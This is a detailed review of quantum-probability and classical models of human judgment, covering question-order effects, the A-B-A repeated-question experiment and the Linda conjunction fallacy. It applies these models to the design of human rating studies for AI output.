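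This noise cancels out in some combinations of estimates but not in others. In classical probability, P(A) + P(B) equals P(A and B) + P(A or B). Each side contains two estimates, so the errors cancel, and in an experiment the two sides differed by only .01 on average. Classical probability also requires P(A and B) + P(A and not B) to equal P(A). The left side has two estimates and the right side has one, so the left should be larger by d. It was larger by .26 on average, and by .23 with A and B swapped. The theory also predicts that two similar sums involving conditional probabilities will be off by d/2, and both were off by .12.

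Costello and Watts calculate that the quantum model cannot produce this pattern, because it makes at least one of the two larger surpluses zero. These results are evidence against a noise-free quantum model of numerical estimates. They are weaker evidence about yes-or-no opinions, and a quantum model with the same counting errors might fit the results as well.

To produce order effects, Costello and Watts add priming, which means that memories used for the first answer are more likely to come to mind for the second. In their formulas, saying yes first raises the chance of a second yes by some amount k, and saying no first raises the chance of a second no by the same k. If a and b are a person's chances of saying yes to A and to B when asked first, the chance of matching answers is

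ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) + k

Swapping a and b changes nothing, so the equality holds. The value of k depends on how strong the priming is and on how often A and B go together in memory.

The order effects themselves are harder for the model to reproduce. More than half of the respondents trusted each man when his question came first. For a single person with those probabilities, the formulas predict more trust in each man when his question comes second, but trust in Gore fell by 9.5 points. The model can produce this drop if respondents differ, for instance if priming is strongest among people who trust Gore and distrust Clinton. The equality still holds with such differences. But Costello and Watts don't fit such a mixture to the poll, so they explain the equality better than they explain the order effect.

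### Learning from one's own answer

Moreira and de Barros (2021), in *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates*, treat a question as an experiment that people perform on their own beliefs. Someone unsure about Clinton thinks it over, notices a leaning toward no and takes that leaning as new evidence. Bayes's rule, the classical formula for revising beliefs, then also changes the person's view of Gore, because the two beliefs are linked.

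In their example, a person initially thinks it 40% likely that Clinton is honest and 70% likely that Gore is. Suppose the person also thinks it 35% likely that both are honest. Reflecting on Clinton multiplies the probability of each case where he is honest by .4 and each case where he is dishonest by .6. After rescaling the probabilities to total 1, the probability that Gore is honest falls from 70% to 67%. Reflecting on Gore first instead raises the probability that Clinton is honest from 40% to 45%. As in the poll, Clinton gains from coming second and Gore loses. The first question has no effect on the second if the two beliefs are unrelated or if the person is exactly undecided on the first.

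This model does not generally satisfy the equality, but it comes close. Moreira and de Barros's formula gives a violation of 1.4 points for these beliefs and less than 6 points for any starting beliefs. Most of the 70 surveys could not reliably detect violations of that size. Confirming the equality in each survey separately is therefore weak evidence against models that only approximate it, although small violations in the same direction would show up in the pooled data.

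The model also has trouble matching the actual poll. Slightly more than half of the people with an opinion trusted Clinton when his question came first. When a person leans toward yes on Clinton and the two beliefs are positively linked, the model predicts a gain for Gore. So this account, too, can fit the poll only if respondents differ from one another. Moreira and de Barros point out that their model has three adjustable numbers, while the simplest quantum model needs at least four, but they leave the comparison with real data to future work.

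### The Grand Reciprocity test

The flat quantum model, in which each answer is a line, requires all four chances of repeating the first answer to be equal, but the six data sets in Wang and Busemeyer's paper violate this requirement. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues call such models non-degenerate and the requirement the Grand Reciprocity equations, after the law of reciprocity in physics, under which the chance of moving from one line to another is the same in both directions.

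Boyer-Kassem and colleagues tested the equations on all 72 data sets, making six comparisons in each and correcting for multiple comparisons. The median data set failed four comparisons, and 65 failed at least one, so the simplest quantum models are wrong for those 65. The seven that passed are the ones without a significant order effect, so a classical model that ignores order is enough to explain them.

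But the equations are less reliable than the QQ equality when researchers pool answers from different people. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues argue that the equations hold for a population even if the angle between the lines varies from person to person, since averaging both sides of an equation keeps them equal. This argument does not work for survey percentages, because people who say yes to the first question may be a different mix from people who say no.

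Suppose half of the respondents see Clinton and Gore as very similar and repeat their first answer 90% of the time, while the other half repeat it only 50% of the time. Suppose also that the first half trust Clinton 90% of the time and the second half only 10% of the time. Then 90% of the people who say yes to Clinton belong to the first half, and the pooled chance of a second yes is .9 × .90 + .1 × .50, or 86%. Among those who say no to Clinton, the proportions are reversed, and the chance of a second no is only 54%. The pooled data violate the equations even though each half satisfies them. The test therefore rules out a non-degenerate model in which everyone has the same angle, but not a model in which the angles differ.

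The QQ equality avoids this problem because it compares shares of the whole group, not shares of the people who gave a particular first answer. Individual violations could cancel in these shares, so confirming the equality in pooled data does not show that it holds for each person.

Degenerate quantum models, which represent each answer by a plane or a larger subspace, do not have to satisfy the Grand Reciprocity equations. The main prediction left to test is the QQ equality, which also holds in some classical models.

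Boyer-Kassem and colleagues warn that adding dimensions only when the data require it looks ad hoc. Physicists usually justify extra dimensions by a symmetry in the system, and they can sometimes separate them in an experiment, for example with a magnetic field. The psychological equivalent would be to divide a broad question, such as whether Clinton is honest, into elementary questions whose answers are each represented by a single line. The equations would then apply to those questions, though Boyer-Kassem and colleagues admit that they may be hard to find.

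### A test with a third question

The projection model implies the equality for any starting belief vector, so it should still hold when people have just answered a third question. Švogor (2018) tested this in a master's thesis at the University of Rijeka in Croatia, *Kvantno probabilističko modeliranje u kognitivnoj psihologiji*. The 521 participants saw a watercolor painted for the experiment and said whether they liked it, would hang it on their wall and thought it was expensive. Between 83 and 91 people answered in each of the six possible orders.

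Question order made a large difference. When the liking question came last, 41% liked the painting if the price question had come first, but only 16% did if the wall question had come first. The values of q ranged from about 1 to 14 points in absolute value, and none differed significantly from zero. With groups this small, even a 14-point violation could go undetected.

Švogor also reports that an earlier question changed q for two of the three pairs, with z-scores of −29 and −26. A z-score measures a difference in units of its typical sampling error, and a score beyond about 2 in either direction counts as significant. Scores as large as Švogor's are not believable for differences of a few points between groups of fewer than 100 people. A standard calculation from the percentages in the thesis gives about 0.3 and 1.5, so the experiment provides no good evidence for or against the prediction.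 Reliably detecting a 5-point change in q would require more than 2,000 people in each order.

### Using the equality with rating data

The equality is better established than its explanation. None of the 70 surveys involved AI output, so a project that collects ratings of such output would have to test the equality on its own data.

A clear violation in a large sample might mean that instructions between the questions influenced the raters, or that raters repeat a yes more readily than a no. A result close to zero would not justify building a quantum model of the raters, because copying could produce it too.

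The competing explanations also suggest different remedies. If raters copy their first answer out of convenience, putting the questions on separate screens may help, and the second answers should be given less weight. If answering the first question makes raters reconsider the second, their second answers are sincere, and separate screens may change little. An experiment that varies whether the questions share a screen, or the delay between them, could help distinguish these cases.

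In all of these models, the second question does not affect the answer to the first. A project that randomizes the question order can therefore estimate the share of yes answers to each question from first answers alone, though those estimates leave out half of the answers.

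## Asking the same question twice: the A-B-A experiment

Suppose Gallup had asked people about Clinton, then about Gore, and then about Clinton again. Most people would presumably give the same answer about Clinton both times. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, call this "response replicability" and point out that the projection model cannot produce both it and an order effect. Jerome Busemeyer, one of the four authors, had helped create the projection model.

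The argument does not cover every question. Someone who wants to eat a chocolate bar may stop wanting it after hearing "Do you want to lose weight?", but probably wouldn't change their answer to "Do you like chocolate?" Khrennikov and colleagues think the Clinton and Gore questions resemble the one about liking chocolate. They call it only "almost certain" that people would repeat their answers to such questions, because they knew of no systematic study. Even so, finding both repeated answers and an order effect for a single pair of questions would refute the model for that pair.

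### Why an intervening question undoes the first answer

In the flat example, a person who says yes to Clinton is certain to say yes again if the same question follows immediately. But asking about Gore in between moves the belief vector onto one of the Gore lines, and the chance of a yes to Clinton is .50 from either line. The model therefore predicts that half of the people who said they trust Clinton will say they don't when asked again.

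At other angles the loss is smaller. If the two "yes" lines are an angle α apart, the chance of returning to the first answer is

cos⁴α + sin⁴α

The two terms cover the two possible answers about Gore. The chance is 94% at 10 degrees and 79% at 20 degrees. It reaches 100% only at 0 or 90 degrees, where the order of the questions makes no difference.

Tull and Ozawa give a short proof for any number of dimensions. As before, A and B are the projectors for "yes to Clinton" and "yes to Gore", and BA means applying A first and then B. If people who say yes to both men always say yes to Clinton again, the vector that BA produces must already lie in the "yes to Clinton" subspace. Applying A again changes nothing, so ABA = BA. Projectors are symmetric, so we can reverse the order of the letters on both sides, which gives ABA = AB. Therefore AB = BA, and the order effect disappears.

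This proof assumes that people repeat their answers whatever their initial beliefs. Ozawa and Khrennikov (2022), in *Nondistributivity of Human Logic and Violation of Response Replicability Effect*, prove that the two effects cannot occur together even for a single belief vector. This stronger result matters because psychologists cannot choose participants' initial state of mind.

Treating answers as noisy doesn't resolve the conflict either. Physicists have a more general kind of measurement in which the outcome reflects the state only imperfectly. But Khrennikov and colleagues show that if people are certain to repeat an answer when asked the same question twice in a row, these measurements reduce to ordinary projections and the conflict returns.

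An obvious reply is that people remember what they said and do not want to contradict themselves. Khrennikov and colleagues accept that this may be true, but ask why memory does not also interfere where the quantum model succeeds, and why psychologists would still need quantum theory if they can fall back on everyday explanations.

Classical models of choice have the same problem when they assume a new random error at each choice, as the Bradley-Terry model does. If response A scores 1 point higher than response B, the model predicts that a rater will pick A 73% of the time. If the errors are independent, the rater will make the same choice twice with a probability of .73² + .27², or only 61%. Khrennikov and colleagues note that researchers who test such models never repeat a question back to back, but put filler trials in between so that participants forget their earlier choice.

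### The 2017 experiment

Busemeyer and Wang tested the A-B-A sequence in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (2017). They recruited 325 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The participants judged 12 pairs of issues that had produced order effects in earlier research, such as abortion with and without a specified reason, or military force in Afghanistan and in Iraq.

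One pair of questions concerned Barack Obama, then president, and the state of the country. Participants first rated their approval of Obama on a slider from 0 to 100 and memorized a three-digit number. On the next screen they rated their satisfaction with the way things were going in the country and memorized a second number. They then typed in both numbers and rated Obama again. Busemeyer and Wang used the numbers and the fine scale to make the first rating harder to remember. They admit this may not have worked, since participants recalled almost all the numbers correctly and each pair took less than a minute.

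Many ratings changed. Busemeyer and Wang calculated the standard deviation of each participant's 12 changes, which measures their typical size, and found that it averaged about 10 points. It was below 3.5 for a quarter of the participants, which imprecise use of the slider could mostly explain, but above 15 for another quarter.

These figures measure how far ratings moved, not how many people switched from approval to disapproval. The model predicts few such switches. Even for the most different pair of issues that Busemeyer and Wang simulated, only 10% of people would cross the midpoint of the scale. An experiment with yes-or-no answers would need many participants to show whether the results fit the model's prediction or whether everyone simply repeats their first answer.

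The model also predicts which pairs of issues should produce the most change. In this version, which Busemeyer and Wang had developed earlier for rating scales, the first rating acts as an anchor and the next question shifts it. The less A and B have in common, the more a question about B changes the opinion on A. Pairs with a weak correlation between A and B should therefore also have a weak correlation between the first and second ratings of A. Across the 12 pairs, these two correlations were themselves correlated at .86. In 10 of the 12 pairs, the second rating of A also correlated more strongly with the rating of B than the first rating had.

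A simple classical account predicts both results. Suppose participants move their rating of A 30% of the way toward their rating of B, and the two sets of ratings are equally spread out. If A and B correlate at .8, the two ratings of A will correlate at .98. If A and B correlate at only .2, the two ratings of A will correlate at .93. In both cases, the second rating of A correlates more strongly with B than the first does. Careless answering could also contribute, because it weakens both kinds of correlation for the issues people care least about.

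Busemeyer and Wang argue that the quantum model is distinctive because it predicts both that people should repeat their ratings perfectly when A comes twice in a row and that they should repeat them imperfectly when an incompatible question comes in between. Ordinary measurement error would produce imperfect repetition in both cases. But Busemeyer and Wang left out the condition in which A comes twice in a row because the delay would have been shorter and the first rating easier to recall. These are sensible reasons, but the omission leaves half of the distinctive prediction untested.

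### The instruction to reconsider

The wording of the final question raises a more serious objection. The question began "Now given that you have just thought about how satisfied you are" and asked for the participant's approval of Obama "AT THIS MOMENT". This comes close to telling participants to let the second issue influence their answer. Those who moved the slider may have been cooperating with the experimenters, and the final question is arguably a different question from the first.

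Busemeyer and Wang chose the wording because the projection model describes people who make a new judgment each time, so participants who merely recall their first answer do not test it. However, Khrennikov and colleagues were arguing about what people do without prompting. The experiment shows that people revise their ratings when an experimenter encourages them to, which neither side had denied.

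Fuyama, Khrennikov and Ozawa (2025), in *Quantum-like cognition and decision-making in the light of quantum measurement theory*, report that this is still the only A-B-A experiment and that its interpretation remains in dispute. Busemeyer himself now calls the results controversial in *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (2025), written with Ozawa and two others. He and his coauthors add that there is very little evidence even for the common belief that people always repeat their answer when asked the same question twice in a row. The theoretical conflict is certain, but nobody has shown how often it occurs in people's actual answers.

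### Three models with memory

Busemeyer and colleagues compare three models in which people can repeat their answers and still show order effects. The models draw on quantum instruments, which E. B. Davies and J. T. Lewis introduced in 1970. An instrument specifies the probability of each answer and the state of mind that follows it. In the projection model, a single projection determines both, whereas an instrument can combine the same answer probabilities with a different change in the state.

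Ozawa and Khrennikov developed the first of these models in two steps. In *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology* (2019), everyone who answers one question adopts the opposite view on the other. This model produces order effects and repeated answers, but it implies that nobody trusts both Clinton and Gore. *Modeling Combination of Question Order Effect, Response Replicability Effect, and QQ-Equality* (2020) presents a more realistic version in which people differ. Each person starts with a definite opinion of each man. Some people keep both opinions when they answer. Others make their opinion of the second man match what they said about the first, and the rest make it the opposite.

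Suppose a person distrusts Clinton and trusts Gore, but changes the second opinion to match the first one given. If asked about Clinton first, this person says no, starts to distrust Gore and says no to Gore as well. If asked about Gore first, the person says yes to both. The order therefore affects the answers, but repeating the first question after the second gets the same answer as before, because the two opinions now agree and the person has no reason to change either.

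The Ozawa-Khrennikov model closely resembles the classical model of copying and reversing and satisfies the QQ equality for the same reason, but in it people change their opinions as well as their answers. Tull and Ozawa rewrite it as a deterministic classical model and report that it fits the Clinton and Gore poll with an error of 0.75%. The changes that the two questions cause depend on their order, and Fuyama and colleagues still regard this dependence as non-classical. But the switch that one question reads and another flips has this property too, and it is purely classical. The Ozawa-Khrennikov model keeps the formalism of quantum theory but gives up the original idea that the two questions are incompatible.

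The second model, which Busemeyer proposed in 2023, still represents A and B as incompatible questions but adds a record of past answers. People answer A and B by projection, as before, so the model still predicts order effects and the QQ equality. When people are asked A again, judgment-based responders reconsider it and may change their answer. Memory-based responders in effect answer a different question, "What did I say last time?", and repeat their first answer.

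Busemeyer and colleagues introduce the third model themselves. In it, each person has a belief state and a separate memory state, which records "yes", "no" or "not yet asked" for each question. People consult their beliefs only if they have no record of an earlier answer. A person may therefore repeat that Clinton is trustworthy even though the Gore question has left them unsure. As published, the model represents beliefs in two dimensions, so it has the same difficulty as the flat model in fitting the four repetition probabilities from the Clinton and Gore poll. To fit those data, it would need either more dimensions or different angles for different people.

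| Model | Before the first question | Why order matters | Answer when A returns after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | No definite answers to both questions | Questions are incompatible | Can change |
| Ozawa-Khrennikov | Definite opinions on both | Answering one question changes the opinion on the other | Always the same |
| Two kinds of responder | No definite answers to both questions | Questions are incompatible | Can change for judgment-based responders |
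| Separate memory state | No definite answers to both questions | Questions are incompatible | Always the same |

Of the three models with memory, only the one with two kinds of responder predicts changed answers, so it fits the 2017 experiment best, but it is also the hardest to refute. Suppose 90% of people repeat their first answer. This could happen if 80% of people rely on memory and the other 20% judge again and repeat their answer half the time. It could also happen if nobody relies on memory and everyone has a 90% chance of reaching the same judgment. The repetition rate alone cannot distinguish these cases, and the model does not predict who will rely on memory or when. Busemeyer and colleagues note that the Ozawa-Khrennikov model could also allow changed answers if it included more types of people, as long as it still satisfied the QQ equality.

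### Showing a rater the same item twice

A project that collects human feedback can check its raters by showing them the same comparison twice and counting how often they give the same answer both times. The A-B-A problem gives reason to doubt both that agreement shows reliability and that disagreement is noise.

The rater in the earlier example picks response A 73% of the time and would make the same choice twice 61% of the time if the choices were independent. If this rater copies the first choice from memory in 87% of repeats, the agreement rate rises to 95%. A developer who treats the two choices as independent would estimate a score difference of about 3.6, although the true difference is 1, and would think the rater far more certain than they are. The rater might even have changed their mind since the first choice and still repeat it, as in the model with a separate memory state.

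Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. A rater may prefer the friendlier of two replies, answer a question about factual errors, and then prefer the other reply when shown the pair again. The question about errors drew the rater's attention to something they had overlooked, so the change is not a sign of carelessness. Discarding such raters as unreliable would remove people who reconsider, while keeping those who can remember their first choice and repeat it.

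The models suggest a way to separate memory from the influence of what came between, although this design is an inference from them and nobody has tested it on AI ratings. A project could vary two things at random:

- **The delay.** Some raters see the pair again after five unrelated filler items, and others after 200.
- **The question just before the repeat.** Some raters say which of the two replies has more factual errors, and others say which has more paragraphs. Both questions make the rater look at the pair again, but only the one about errors asks for a judgment of quality.

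The repeated comparison should match the first exactly, with the replies in the same positions and no reminder of the earlier choice. A stable preference should last through the delay, so if agreement after the paragraph question falls as the delay grows, people were probably remembering their first choice. Tiredness and real changes of opinion can also build up over 200 items, however. If agreement at the same delay is lower after the question about errors than after the paragraph question, the question about errors has changed some choices. The direction of the changes is a further check, because reconsidering should shift choices toward the reply with fewer errors, while random mistakes should go both ways.

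The effect of the question about errors may appear only after the long delay, since raters who still remember their first choice can repeat it. Disagreement after the long delay and the paragraph question is the closest of these measurements to pure noise. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop in agreement from 85% to 80%, the project would need about 900 repeated comparisons in each group, or more if the same raters contribute many of them.

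## The Linda problem: judging a conjunction more likely than its part

Supporters of the projection model also apply it to single questions with two parts, such as whether a reply is "helpful and harmless". They assume that people answer the parts silently, one after the other. Their main example is the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in the early 1980s. Participants read about Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her present life by probability. Most ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller".

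Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so this ranking breaks the rule that a conjunction is no likelier than either of its parts. Psychologists call the error the conjunction fallacy. It also appears when people give numbers. Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors*, cite a 1984 study by Morier and Borgida with these average judgments:

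| Statement about Linda | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| Feminist | .83 |
| Feminist or bank teller | .60 |
| Feminist and bank teller | .36 |
| Bank teller | .26 |

The judgments in the table include a second error, the disjunction fallacy. People judged "feminist or bank teller" less likely than "feminist", although the first covers every case in which Linda is a feminist.

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group. She resembles a typical feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller. Critics accept that resemblance matters but find the idea too vague to predict how large the error will be.

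### Did people misread the question?

Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" may take the shorter statement to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Either statement could then be more likely, because neither would include the other. To prevent this reading, some researchers listed "bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate option, and others showed the two statements to different people. The fallacy persisted in both cases, according to reviews by Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the gap between subjective probability and probability judgments*, and by Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016), in *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy*.

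The word "probable" may also cause confusion, because in everyday speech it can mean "plausible" or "in keeping with the story". Researchers can avoid the word by asking people to choose between bets. In an experiment that Busemeyer and colleagues describe, participants preferred a bet that cigarette taxes would rise and teenage smoking would fall over a bet only that teenage smoking would fall. The second bet wins whenever the first does, so their preference was a mistake that a misunderstanding of "probable" can't explain.

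A third doubt is about asking for the probability of a single case. Linda either is or is not a bank teller, and some psychologists argue that people reason better about counts, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. Huang and colleagues report that asking about counts can reduce the fallacy but rarely removes it. Misreadings therefore probably inflate the error rate in the original problem, but they do not explain the whole effect.

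### How the quantum model produces the fallacy

Busemeyer and colleagues treat "feminist" and "bank teller" as incompatible questions. Few people have thought about feminism and bank work together, so they have no ready beliefs about the combinations and must consider the questions one at a time. The story makes it hard to picture Linda as a bank teller. Once people decide that she is a feminist, they think less about the details of the story and more about feminists in general, some of whom work in banks.

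A flat example shows how this works. Put "bank teller" at 0 degrees, "feminist" at 40 degrees and the belief vector at 80 degrees. Probabilities are squared projections, as in the Clinton and Gore poll, so

p(teller) = cos² 80° = .03

p(feminist) = cos² 40° = .59

p(feminist, then teller) = .59 × .59 = .34

The second .59 is the chance of "teller" after "feminist", because those two lines are also 40 degrees apart. In the model, the conjunction is therefore 11 times as probable as "bank teller" alone.

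The law of total probability fails here. "Not feminist" lies at 130 degrees, and the sequence "not feminist, then teller" has a probability of .17. The two sequences that end in "teller" add up to .515, but the directly judged probability is only .03. The gap is the interference term:

.030 − .515 = −.485

The effect arises because the projections can be negative before we square them. The route through "feminist" contributes .587 and the one through "not feminist" contributes −.413. When people judge "bank teller" directly, these numbers mostly cancel, leaving .174, whose square is .03. If people settle the feminism question first, we square each number separately, so they don't cancel.

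The same angles produce the disjunction fallacy. In the model, "feminist or bank teller" is true unless people conclude "not a teller" and then "not a feminist". This gives it a probability of .43, below the .59 for "feminist". The model's probabilities for all four statements follow the order that Morier and Borgida found. Busemeyer and colleagues prove that the model must produce this order whenever both fallacies occur.

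The model fits the sizes of people's estimates less well. With "feminist" at 49 degrees and the belief vector at 73, the two-dimensional model matches three of Morier and Borgida's averages to within one percentage point, but it gives "bank teller" a probability of 9%, when the average estimate was 26%. Adding dimensions could probably fix this, but it would also add adjustable parameters.

### What the model rules out

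The probability of the sequence is the probability of the first answer multiplied by the chance of the second answer after it:

p(feminist, then teller) = p(feminist) × p(teller after feminist)

The last factor cannot exceed 1, so the sequence can never be more likely than "feminist" alone. Under this model, people may judge the conjunction more likely than its less likely part, but not more likely than both parts. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) stated that only careless or noisy responses could lead people to rank the conjunction above both.

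The result depends on the order of the silent questions. If people considered "bank teller" first, the sequence would have a probability of .03 × .59, or .02, and there would be no fallacy. Busemeyer and colleagues therefore add to the quantum axioms a rule that people start with the likelier event unless one event causes the other. Costello and Watts (2016), in *A test of two models of probability judgment*, object that people would have to judge both events to know which is likelier, and that for incompatible events the result depends on which they judge first. Busemeyer and colleagues think that people can easily make a rough ranking before any careful estimate. That is plausible for Linda, but less so for two events of similar probability.

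Some evidence suggests that the order of the ratings matters. In a 2003 experiment by Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues, participants who rated the conjunction first gave it an average of .26, against .18 for the unlikely event alone. Participants who rated the unlikely event first gave averages of .17 for the conjunction and .14 for the event, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The quantum explanation is that the second group had already started from the unlikely event and kept to that order. But people who have just written down a low number for "bank teller" may simply notice that "feminist bank teller" cannot be higher.

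The evidence favors the quantum model more clearly over the idea that people average the two probabilities. Averaging explains why .36 lies between .26 and .83, but it predicts a large error for "Linda is a bank teller and is not a bank teller". The quantum model gives that statement a probability of zero. Busemeyer and colleagues cite research in which errors fell sharply when the two events excluded each other. They also cite a study in which the fallacy disappeared after people had direct experience with the pairs of events. The quantum model predicts this if experience makes the questions compatible.

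As with order effects, Tull and Ozawa find that a classical model can explain the Linda judgments without quantum probability if one judgment can change the next. For instance, the thought "she is a feminist" might make it easier to imagine Linda working at a bank.

### The fallacy as noise

Costello and Watts explain the fallacy without any such change. In their theory of noisy memories, people count remembered or imagined cases and miscount each one with probability d, which pulls every estimate toward 50%. They add that a conjunction is harder to check than a single event, so it has an extra error e:

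judged P(A and B) = (1 − 2(d + e)) × P(A and B) + d + e

Suppose d and e are both .15, and a person's underlying probabilities are .97 for "feminist", .16 for "bank teller" and .15 for both. These numbers obey classical probability. From them, the formulas predict average judgments of .83, .26 and .36, which match Morier and Borgida's results. For "feminist or bank teller", the formulas predict .69, but the observed average was .60. The noise model therefore fits three of the four averages, as the flat quantum model does.

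Huang and colleagues raise several objections to the noise explanation. Noise pulls high probabilities down, so it cannot explain the conjunction fallacies that other researchers have found above 50%. The explanation also implies that people give some probability to absurd events, such as a flying cat made of cheese being outside the house. And it works only if people draw a new sample of cases for each judgment. Someone who reused the sample from the "bank teller" judgment could not find more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers in it.

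Costello and Watts tested the two theories on sums that equal zero in classical probability. They asked 66 people about nine pairs of weather events, such as "cold" and "windy". For simplicity, they ignored the extra error e. In the table, x is an interference term that can be positive or negative. The last column is calculated from the angles in the Linda example (0, 40 and 80 degrees), with A as "bank teller", B as "feminist" and the more likely event always first.

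| Sum | Noise model | Quantum model, A always first | Quantum model, Linda example |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B, not A) − P(A or B) | d | 0 | .00 |
| P(B) + P(A, not B) − P(A or B) | d | x | .33 |
| P(A and B) + P(A, not B) − P(A) | d | 0 | .48 |
| P(A and B) + P(B, not A) − P(B) | d | −x | .16 |
| P(A and B) + P(A, not B) + P(B, not A) − P(A or B) | 2d | 0 | .48 |

All 45 averages were positive, from .11 to .67. Costello and Watts concluded that the noise model was right, because a quantum model with a fixed order makes three of the sums zero and gives the other two opposite signs. They also report that the fifth sum was about twice as large as the others, as the noise model predicts, but this is not further evidence because the fifth sum equals the first plus the third whatever numbers people give.

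The test is also weaker evidence against the quantum model than it seems, because Costello and Watts set aside the rule that people start with the likelier event. That rule can make four of the five sums positive, as the last column shows, so the third or the fourth sum must be zero only if the order is fixed. The noise model still does better in this experiment. It predicts positive values for every sum and every pair, whereas the quantum model would lead us to expect sums of zero, because people know enough about cold and windy days for the questions to be compatible.

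### Asking about Linda in two orders

If people silently answer "Is Linda a feminist?" and then "Is Linda a bank teller?", researchers can ask the two questions aloud. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues did this with 1,152 students in France, using yes-or-no questions in both orders. Besides Linda, the students read about three other people from research on the fallacy:

- Bill, an unimaginative man who might be an accountant or play jazz
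- Mr. F., a randomly chosen man who might be over 55 or have had a heart attack
- K., a Russian woman who might live in New York or work as an interpreter

Some students answered on paper and others on a computer, which made seven tasks in all.

The simplest quantum models, which represent each answer by a line, failed the Grand Reciprocity equations in every task. This counts against Riccardo Franco's account in *The conjunction fallacy and interference effects* (2007), which uses only such models. More general quantum models must still satisfy the QQ equality. They must also produce an order effect, because compatible questions cannot produce the fallacy. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues conclude that the results of three of the seven tasks refute these models too.

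The strongest of the three results comes from one of the two Linda tasks, in which 55% of students gave different answers to the two questions when the bank question came first, compared with 35% when the feminism question came first. The QQ equality requires these percentages to be equal, and the 20-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

The other two refutations, for K. and for Mr. F. on a computer, are weaker. They rest on order effects that Boyer-Kassem and colleagues judged negligible because they were probably smaller than 10 points. The quantum model requires an order effect, but it can be smaller than 10 points, and the Mr. F. questions did show a significant order effect when asked on paper.

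The published counts also allow a more direct test of the model, which can explain the fallacy only if more people say yes to "feminist" and then yes to "bank teller" than say yes to "bank teller" when it is asked first. In the Linda task with the 20-point gap, 2.7% said yes to both questions in that order, and 7.8% said yes to "bank teller" when it was asked first. The corresponding comparison contradicted this requirement in six of the seven tasks. The exception was the other Linda task, where four of 147 students gave both yeses and two of 155 said yes to "bank teller" when it was asked first.

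This is a serious problem for a model that uses one belief vector for both answers and probability judgments, but it is less conclusive about how people silently judge a conjunction. Morier and Borgida's participants gave "bank teller" an average probability of .26, while at most 8% of the French students said yes to it. People who think something is 26% likely mostly answer no, so the share of yes answers is a poor substitute for a judged probability.

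### Seventy-eight judgments about an election

Huang and colleagues collected a much larger set of probability judgments just before the 2020 US presidential election. Their 1,162 participants each used a slider from 0 to 100 to make 78 judgments about Joe Biden or Donald Trump winning particular states, such as Ohio and Michigan. Some questions were about single states, and others combined states with "and", "or" or "if".

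In 59.4% of cases, people rated a conjunction as more likely than at least one of its parts. They rated it as more likely than only one part in 22.7% of cases and more likely than both in 36.7%. Double errors were more common than single ones, although the 2011 quantum model allows them only as response errors. Huang and colleagues, who include Busemeyer and Pothos, accept that quantum probabilities alone cannot explain these data.

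Even a one-point difference counted as an error in these percentages, so a double error on one pair may reflect only an imprecise slider movement. If someone gave three ratings at random, the conjunction would be the highest about a third of the time, which is close to the observed rate of double errors. But participants were not simply answering at random, since a random model fits their 78 judgments much worse than the other models do. Participants who did better on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers also made fewer conjunction errors.

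Another result is harder to attribute to random error. The probabilities that people gave to a Biden win and a Trump win in the same state added up to about 120% on average. Neither classical nor quantum probability allows this, and noise that pulls estimates toward 50% would leave the total at 100%.

Huang and colleagues propose the Quantum Sequential Sampler to account for these findings. The model assumes underlying probabilities that obey classical rules except for an adjustable amount of interference. To turn a probability into a rating, it starts near the middle of the scale and moves up or down in small random steps, with upward steps more frequent when the underlying probability is high. A bias toward upward steps explains totals above 100%.

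They compared this model with the Bayesian Sampler, which is closely related to Costello and Watts's theory. In the Bayesian Sampler, people count imagined cases and then adjust the result toward the middle. The table uses the Bayesian information criterion, which measures misfit and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter, so lower values are better.

| Model | Adjustable numbers | Average score |
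|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | 0 | 718.4 |
| Bayesian Sampler | 9 | 662.9 |
| Sequential Sampler without interference | 9 | 618.3 |
| Quantum Sequential Sampler | 10 | 616.5 |

The full model beats the Bayesian Sampler by 46.4 points, and by 44.6 points without interference, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the full model's account of how people move the slider. On an earlier set of judgments about the weather, the Quantum Sequential Sampler and the Bayesian Sampler fitted about equally well.

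Adding interference still significantly improved the fit for 576 of the 1,162 participants, when chance alone would produce about 58. Models fitted to the other judgments also predicted the conjunctions slightly better with interference than without it. But Huang and colleagues did not give the classical version an extra parameter of its own, such as additional noise for conjunctions, so the comparison shows that many people treat conjunctions differently from single events, but not that the difference is quantum.

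### "Helpful and harmless" on a rating form

Some rating forms ask raters to judge separately whether a reply is helpful and whether it is harmless, and then to judge overall whether it is both. None of the experiments above used ratings of AI output, so they do not establish whether these overall judgments break the conjunction rule. Whether the rule applies also depends on the form.

The conjunction rule applies to yes-or-no questions. A rater who calls a reply "both helpful and harmless" but not "helpful" has contradicted themselves. Across many raters, the share who call a reply both helpful and harmless should not exceed the share who call it helpful or the share who call it harmless.

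The Linda problem is only partly analogous to rating AI replies, because the conjunction rule does not apply to graded scores. Suppose a rater gives a reply 2 out of 7 for helpfulness, 7 for harmlessness and 5 overall. The overall score is higher than the helpfulness score, but the rater has made no error, because a score measures how much of a quality the reply has, not how likely the reply is to have it. An overall score can reasonably be an average of its parts, whereas the probability of a conjunction cannot exceed the probability of either part.

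Developers can create an apparent fallacy by converting scores into labels. If they count 4 or more as "good", the reply above is labeled good overall but not helpful, although the rater did nothing wrong. Developers who need a strict "both" label can avoid this by asking a yes-or-no question about each quality and combining the answers, so that the label always satisfies the rule.

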